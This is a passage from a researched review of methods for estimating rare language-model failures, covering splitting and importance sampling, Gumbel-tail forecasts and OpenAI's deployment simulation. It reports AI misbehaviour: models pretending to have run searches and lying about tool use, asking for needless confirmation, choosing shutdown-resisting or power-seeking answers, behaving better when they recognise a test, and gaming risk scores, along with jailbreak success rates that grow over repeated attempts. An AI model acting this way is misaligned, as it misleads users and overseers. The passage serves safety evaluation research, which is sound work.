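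*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies the main practical difficulties as choosing the levels and estimating each factor with little computation. For a fixed number of levels, the error is smallest when the factors are equal, but a tester can't arrange that without knowing how the scores are distributed. Adaptive splitting sets the levels as it goes. With 1,000 samples, it might discard the 100 with the lowest scores, set the level at the highest discarded score and draw 100 replacements from above it. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so reaching one in a million takes about 131 rounds and 13,000 replacements. The relative error is then about 12%. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased however many samples each round replaces.

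Their proof assumes that every replacement is an exact, independent draw from above the current level, which Bréhier acknowledges is rarely possible in real applications. The usual approximation is a Metropolis–Hastings walk, in which a copy of a surviving sample takes a series of small random steps and the algorithm rejects any step that would fall below the level. Each step requires another evaluation. If every sample takes 20 steps at each of the last five levels, the six-level example needs about 101,000 evaluations instead of 6,000, which is about 180 times fewer than direct sampling. With too few steps, the copies remain close to the samples they came from, and the true error is larger than 23%.

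The score also has to rise before a failure occurs. If samples score low until they suddenly fail, splitting will discard many that would have failed.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

These methods are hard to check on large models because nobody knows the true probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a test with known answers, using transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with only one, two or four layers. The input is random and the model always picks the next token with the highest score, whereas Angell and colleagues fixed the request and let the answer vary. The task is to estimate how often the model picks a particular token.

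Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on eight input distributions, such as random strings of English words or hexadecimal digits. For each distribution, they measured token probabilities on 4.3 billion random inputs and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

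Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling treats each position separately and samples tokens there more often if they tend to raise the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

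The other two methods do not need to find such an input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its scores. It splits each of about 65,000 recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial activations, and calculates how many would produce the target. Gaussian Logit Difference uses only the scores. It starts from a normal distribution for the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates how often that gap would be zero.

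The table gives results for the four-layer model. The error factor is the root-mean-square error of the logarithm, converted back into a ratio. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 9 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 7 |
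| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 5 |

The constant in the top row stands in for direct sampling. On the one-layer model, the search that treats positions separately did better than the random walk. Wu and Hilton think the order reverses in larger models because interactions between tokens matter more there.

Even the best method's errors are large, and the table makes every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Input search returns zero when it finds no input that produces the target, and the scoring rule Wu and Hilton used is undefined at zero. They therefore adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone testing a real model wouldn't have.

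Search can also fail to find an input that produces a rare output even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. The probability of a given code is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random. This is the main argument for using activations. However, Quadratic Logit Decomposition is still less accurate than search, even with many more samples, because the two parts of an activation are uncorrelated but not independent.

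In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to activations on the same benchmark. Their score is the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative until the target token ranks first. The levels rise towards zero, and the random steps follow a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

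Input search came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison partly because they adjusted the estimates, which corrected its estimates of zero. They also compared the methods without this adjustment. Input search then often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the loss function penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss function penalised underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate.

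Splitting on activations requires many sequential steps for every target token, and it may reach activations that no real text would produce. If the fitted distribution has the wrong tail, running the algorithm longer will not correct the estimate, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this problem. The benchmark is also unreliable for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the "true" value has a relative error of about 48%. No one has shown that results from models with four layers or fewer hold for modern ones.

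### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a splitting method from molecular simulation to text generation. The adapted method needs no substitute model. It starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1, and pauses at checkpoints to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations. Common groups lose some answers and rare groups gain copies, but each group's total weight stays the same.

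Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, 98 look ordinary and two look suspicious, meaning they might become harmful. The algorithm runs 50 continuations from each group. Each ordinary continuation now has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of the suspicious continuations end up harmful and no others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

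The estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm forms the groups. Grouping affects only the variance, which is lowest when answers in the same group have similar chances of ending in failure. Liu and colleagues first grouped answers by the model's internal activations and later switched to the failure score, because a harmfulness score provides little information about the first few words.

The test used a small story-writing model and a prompt that produced a toxic story in about 1.24 of every 100,000 samples. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best grouping matched the precision of direct sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. Grouping by the failure score alone matched direct sampling with only 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many, so both were less precise than direct sampling.

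A gain of 2.16 is modest. The best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, within 4% of the reference value, but single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate being estimated. The reference value is itself uncertain by about 28% because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories. The improvement is clearer in the share of runs that find nothing, which was about 3% for the best version and would be about 84% for direct sampling with the same budget.

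Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from six categories, with 1,024 samples per run. In the three categories in their main results, Weighted Ensemble estimates averaged over five runs were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these failures weren't very rare, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two more common failures, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as they would with direct sampling. Only the rarest showed a clear gain, and five runs are too few to measure it well.

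Weighted Ensemble samples also give more accurate estimates when they are reused after the definition of failure changes. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity score needed to count as a failure, which raised the true probability of failure from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and then reused the old samples to estimate it. The error of the method of Angell and colleagues rose from 3% to 58%, while the error of the Weighted Ensemble versions stayed within about 14%. The error of the first method rose because its substitute model had concentrated on the original failures and rarely produced the newly included ones.

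### The inputs and the test for failure

All of these methods assume a reliable test for failure. None of them corrects the grader errors discussed earlier, so a more efficient method will only produce the same wrong estimate faster. Methods that use the judge's score to decide which answers to continue may also use much of their sampling on answers the judge has scored wrongly.

The tester also has to specify the inputs. Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods need the exact probability of each random input, which nobody knows for real prompts. Their other two methods need only a random sample of inputs, but that sample has to represent real use. Angell and colleagues avoid specifying a distribution by estimating one request at a time, but the risk in use still depends on how often people send each wording. Suppose 99 in 100 users sent Llama-3.1-8B the request with an estimated probability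 of 1.3 in 10 million, and the other user sent a rewording with an estimated probability of 28%. The average would be 0.28%, about 20,000 times the estimate for the original wording, and almost all of that average would come from a phrasing that a small test could easily leave out.

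## Extrapolating from a small test to deployment scale

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and users then send a million more, drawn from the same distribution. Each of the 1,001,000 queries is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the test included it is about 0.1%. A kind of query that comes up once in 100,000 would probably be missing from the test but would appear about ten times in deployment.

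Direct testing therefore becomes less precise as failures get rarer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential sampling, a form of the splitting described earlier. The alternative is to measure how close each test query came to causing a failure and extrapolate to rarer queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prefer extrapolation because importance sampling and splitting work by provoking many failures, which can itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

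### What the theory says about maxima

Give each query a risk score, and let F(x) be the share of queries that score x or less. If the queries are independent,

P(highest of n scores is x or less) = F(x)^n

A small test gives little information about F near its upper end. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, helps by restricting the possible shapes of the upper tail of F. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approximately follows one of three distributions, much as the average of many draws approximately follows a normal distribution. The maximum follows a Fréchet distribution if the tail shrinks like a power of the score, a Weibull if the scores approach a hard limit in a regular way, and a Gumbel if the tail shrinks roughly exponentially.

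The Gumbel case is the easiest to extrapolate. If S(x) is the share of queries that score above x, then for high scores

log S(x) ≈ a × x + b

where a is negative. On a graph of log S against the score, the tail is a straight line. The theorem doesn't say which of the three cases applies to a given model, or how high the scores must be before the line is straight.

### From ten scores to a forecast

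Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this line in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query and converting it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. This score can take any real value, so every forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers expected its maximum to follow a Gumbel distribution partly because of a heuristic analogy with the scaling laws of model training.

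Next they rank the m scores. The highest gets an estimated survival share of 1/(m + 1), the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares to get a and b.

For a deployment of n queries, the forecast is the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

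The published paper has log n − b in the second line, which contradicts the first. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign. Together, the last two lines imply that −log p(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), so it falls as a power of the number of queries.

For example, suppose the highest p is 0.000001 in 100 queries and 0.0001 in 1,000. With only two points, the line passes through both, giving a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. In base 10, −log p fell from 6 to 4. Under the fitted law, −log p is multiplied by the same two thirds with every tenfold increase in queries.

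| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

A forecaster who assumed p itself would keep rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in queries would predict 0.01 for 10,000 queries, 1 for 100,000, and an impossible 100 for a million. The misprinted formula would give 0.99 for 10,000 queries. The researchers can't have used it, because their average absolute errors in the corresponding tests were below 0.02.

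### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and the table above forecasts it directly.

*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The forecast frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which p(n) equals the threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time, and one in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time.

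*Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. In the example, the worst of 100,000 queries fails 1.7% of the time, but the aggregate risk is about 12%. For a million queries, the aggregate risk is about 74%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

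The main tests concerned misuse and used 19 questions about making or handling dangerous chemical and biological materials. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out the answer. The researchers then calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, using the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers.

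They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecast with the highest probability found among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The table gives the average error in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What p measures | Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
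|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| A key word in that sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| One harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| A misaligned multiple-choice answer | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| A misaligned multiple-choice answer | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For worst-query risk in the misuse tests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The better-known figure of 86% within a factor of ten is for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

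The Gumbel forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because a developer may rely on them and release an unsafe model. When the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel method's average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal method hardly improved. For behaviour frequency, the log-normal method got worse with more data, probably because a larger test makes the normal curve fit ordinary queries more closely.

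The multiple-choice tests measured whether a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers that seek power, resist shutdown or copy the model elsewhere. The errors for worst-query risk were probably small partly because the probabilities were already high in the test. When the researchers kept only the questions on which no test prompt had raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

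A model can give the same harmful information in many ways, so one particular sentence is a poor stand-in for a harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecast's average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest. When p was below 50% throughout the test and then passed 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This detection rate doesn't measure how often the method predicts a crossing that doesn't happen.

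The forecasts were less useful for deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The goal was to find the query most likely to cause a failure. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

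All these models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Many newer models reason before they answer, so the probability of a given sentence depends on the reasoning that precedes it and is no longer easy to calculate. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, drawn with repeats from a pool of 100,000. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

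### Testing on unseen queries

Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-query risk, but they used estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, which importance sampling made practical to compute. They needed estimates for many wordings because rewording a request can change that probability a lot.

Their test reused the rewordings described earlier, 7,725 in all, with 25 for each request. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as deployment. Instead of fitting a Gumbel tail, they used the observed distribution directly:

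P(worst of n queries exceeds a threshold) = 1 − (share of evaluation queries at or below the threshold)^n

Angell and colleagues found that these forecasts matched the deployment set well at several thresholds, though they show the match in a graph and give no average error.

This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The split was also random across rewordings, so almost every request had some of its wordings in both sets. The chance that all 25 wordings of a request landed in deployment is about one in 7,000. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it works for new kinds of request. The observed distribution also can't forecast anything worse than the worst evaluation query, because the formula gives zero for any higher threshold.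 A developer who expects far more queries than the test contained still needs a fitted tail.

### Many attempts at the same request

Risk also grows when someone sends the same request many times. Two papers from 2024 found a regular pattern in this growth, Brown and colleagues for mathematical and coding problems and Hughes and colleagues for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. With k attempts per request,

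−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between models and tasks. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling. For a single request, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. They confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts.

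The power law comes from averaging over requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, varies widely. The easy ones succeed quickly, and after many attempts only requests with a tiny p remain. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every request had p = 0.5, the share would be 0.1% after ten attempts and almost zero after 100. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1).

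Their explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, for which the share of prompts that resisted fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant prompts to slow the average decline.

A forecaster can therefore fit the distribution of p and use it to calculate the success rate at any number of attempts, instead of extending a line through the average success rates. But a request with no successes in 10,000 attempts might have a p of one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues count the requests with no successes and choose a distribution that puts the same share of requests in the range where p is too low to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimate had about a tenth of the error of the usual line fit, or matched its accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.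 On real data the true exponent is unknown, but when given all the data, the two methods agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for the harmful prompts.

This power law depends on the requests with the lowest p and describes how many of them will still fail after an attacker's repeated attempts, whereas Jones and colleagues' Gumbel method depends on the highest p and describes how bad the worst request will be. A good fit at one end of the distribution is therefore not evidence of a good fit at the other.

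### When the straight line fails

The Gumbel forecast depends only on the ten highest scores, which span about one factor of ten in rarity whatever the size of the test. Forecasting 100,000 queries from 1,000 extends the line by two more factors of ten, and forecasting a billion extends it by six. If the highest p in 100 queries in the worked example had been 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%, and the forecast for a billion would have been 9% instead of 45%.

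Schwarzer and Niekum divided the forecast error into several parts. The first is noise, which remains even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the ten scores fall at random points along it. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the typical error from noise is about as large as the error from misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of 25. Some of this noise is unavoidable because the worst query that users send is itself random.

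The noise also pushes forecasts upward on average. When the tail is straight, the average forecast at those sizes would be correct for a deployment about 2.7 times as large as the real one. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes this bias, but most of the random error remains. Using more than ten points reduces the noise but may include ordinary queries that don't lie on the line.

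Curvature also contributes to the error. If the true tail is lighter than exponential, the line rises too fast and the forecast is too high. If the tail is heavier, the forecast is too low. Ten noisy points can't reliably show which way the tail bends.

The most serious error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately difficult attacks from a few templates, but 0.32% have endings that an algorithm optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these on average, and a deployment of 891 contains nearly three. The line fitted to the test describes only the template attacks, so the forecast is usually far too low. No method can correct this from the template attacks alone if they carry no information about the optimised ones.

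Real prompts can cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum took real chatbot conversations that a public dataset marks as toxic and scored the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were more often too high, probably because one model had written all the queries for a question from the same instructions, which would make them more alike than real users' queries. A developer therefore can't rely on forecasts being too high as a safety margin.

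Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that the line fitted to a small test predicts the worst results in a larger set. In the password example, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three. The training requires deployment-sized sets of scored examples, and they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

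All these forecasts assume that users will send the same mix of queries that the test contained. Ordinary traffic shifts over time, and attackers change their queries in response to refusals. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error roughly doubled. They also proved that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, so that it includes new kinds of queries as users begin to send them.

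## Predicting a new model's failure rates by replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can use records of what people sent to its last model to estimate what they will send to the next one. In *deployment simulation*, an unreleased model writes new answers to past conversations, and the share of bad answers is the forecast of its failure rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on models in the GPT-5 series. Because the forecast is a failure rate, the developer can later compare it with the rate in real use.

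### How the replay works

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the *prefix*, and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next answer to each prefix in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
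4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the automated graders.
5. The graders label the replayed answers. If they flag 20 of 200,000 for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
6. After release, the same graders label a sample of the model's real answers, and the developer compares the two rates.

The replay covers only one answer per conversation. In real use, the user would respond, and the conversation might go differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

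The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

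The graders, which were also language models, looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing safety test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted its scores into failure rates with a line fitted to the scores and real failure rates of the three earlier models. They could do this for only nine categories. The other forecast, "no change", assumes that the new model will fail as often as the last one.

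The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Direction and size of the changes

To predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common, the researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers. Across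 all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

Half of the errors for Challenging Prompts came from extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. The simulation predicted all three extremism changes correctly, but if each simulation had about 200,000 replays, as the sample sizes suggest, each of those predictions depended on a difference of about one flagged answer.

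A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the study, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But much of this accuracy arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a "no change" forecast, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

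The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found this behaviour before the release.

They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 answers or higher. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 answers, with less than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. This supports the prediction only if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. Calculator hacking is limited evidence of that because it was relatively common.

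### The failure to beat "no change"

The preregistered comparison used a score based on the likelihood of the observed results. If p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate, the loss per answer is

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better, and the expected loss is lowest when p is the true rate. If b is the last model's rate, then for rare events the difference between the two forecasts is approximately

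loss of simulation − loss of "no change" ≈ q × ln(b/p) + p − b

In calculator hacking, for example, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, "no change" forecast the last model's rate of 11.0, and the actual rate was 35.2. The difference is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 per 100,000 answers, and because it is positive, "no change" did better. The table's figures are also per 100,000 answers, and its differences are the published ones, which use unrounded rates.

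| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 ("no change") | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 actual | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
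| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Sum over all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The simulation had a lower loss than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To test whether the simulation was better overall, the researchers recalculated the average difference in loss for every possible combination of signs on the 20 differences, about a million in all. In 66% of the combinations, the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one, so there is no evidence that the simulation beat "no change" (p = 0.66).

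The test doesn't show that the simulation is worse either, because three categories largely determine the result. A typing error in one category was enough to reverse it. The registered version gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look much worse and gave p = 0.20. The team found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes, and the correction changed the difference for that category from about −121 to +100. The original forecasts from March had given p = 0.64.

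The score also gives little weight to rare behaviours. The extremism forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5, and the "no change" forecast was too low by a factor of about 5, yet this category hardly affects the total. A developer that cares most about rare, severe failures would have to weight the categories differently.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better against a forecast of "no change" where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference comes from how the categories are grouped, because the "no change" forecast is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

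The simulation had a lower loss than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but omits the unsuccessful comparison with "no change". OpenAI's shorter account also omits that comparison, and it describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered without mentioning the update after release.

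### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the replay differs from the real product. After release, the researchers could separate these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate)

All the rates on the right except the last come from replays with GPT-5.4. The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic. The second measures the effect of the replay environment, because the model and the traffic are the same as in real use. The two effects can partly cancel each other out.

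The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so these differences must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from the product's, which they have since fixed.

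If an environment error affects both models equally, comparing their simulations removes it. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, which is much closer to the actual 63.4. But the correction makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110.

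Failure rates also changed while a model was in use. For the median category, rates varied more between weeks within one deployment than between one model and the next. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with new models. Some of the weekly variation comes from updates to the models' standing instructions, and some is probably chance. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear in the sample less than once a week on average.

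The simulation drew its prefixes from the whole period when the earlier model was in use. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts. The "no change" forecast also depends on which weeks of the old model's record the developer uses.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the forecast too low. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 answers when it thinks a conversation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 99% of test prompts, the measured rate will be 0.1 per 100,000. If it suspects 5% of conversations both in replays and in real use, the measured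 and real rates will both be 9.5 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also used automated monitors to search the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested and, separately, for reasoning about oversight.

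| Measure | Real use | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Most of the conventional tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The first row overstates how often awareness of being tested would affect behaviour, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

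In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but a candidate model has to continue conversations that another model began, and it might notice the difference. The GPT-5.4 forecast provides some reassurance. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning included mentions of being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers, compared with 2.2 in real use.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

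Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. The developer can rarely recreate all of these as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from OpenAI employees' use of the coding agent Codex. The imitating model had access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

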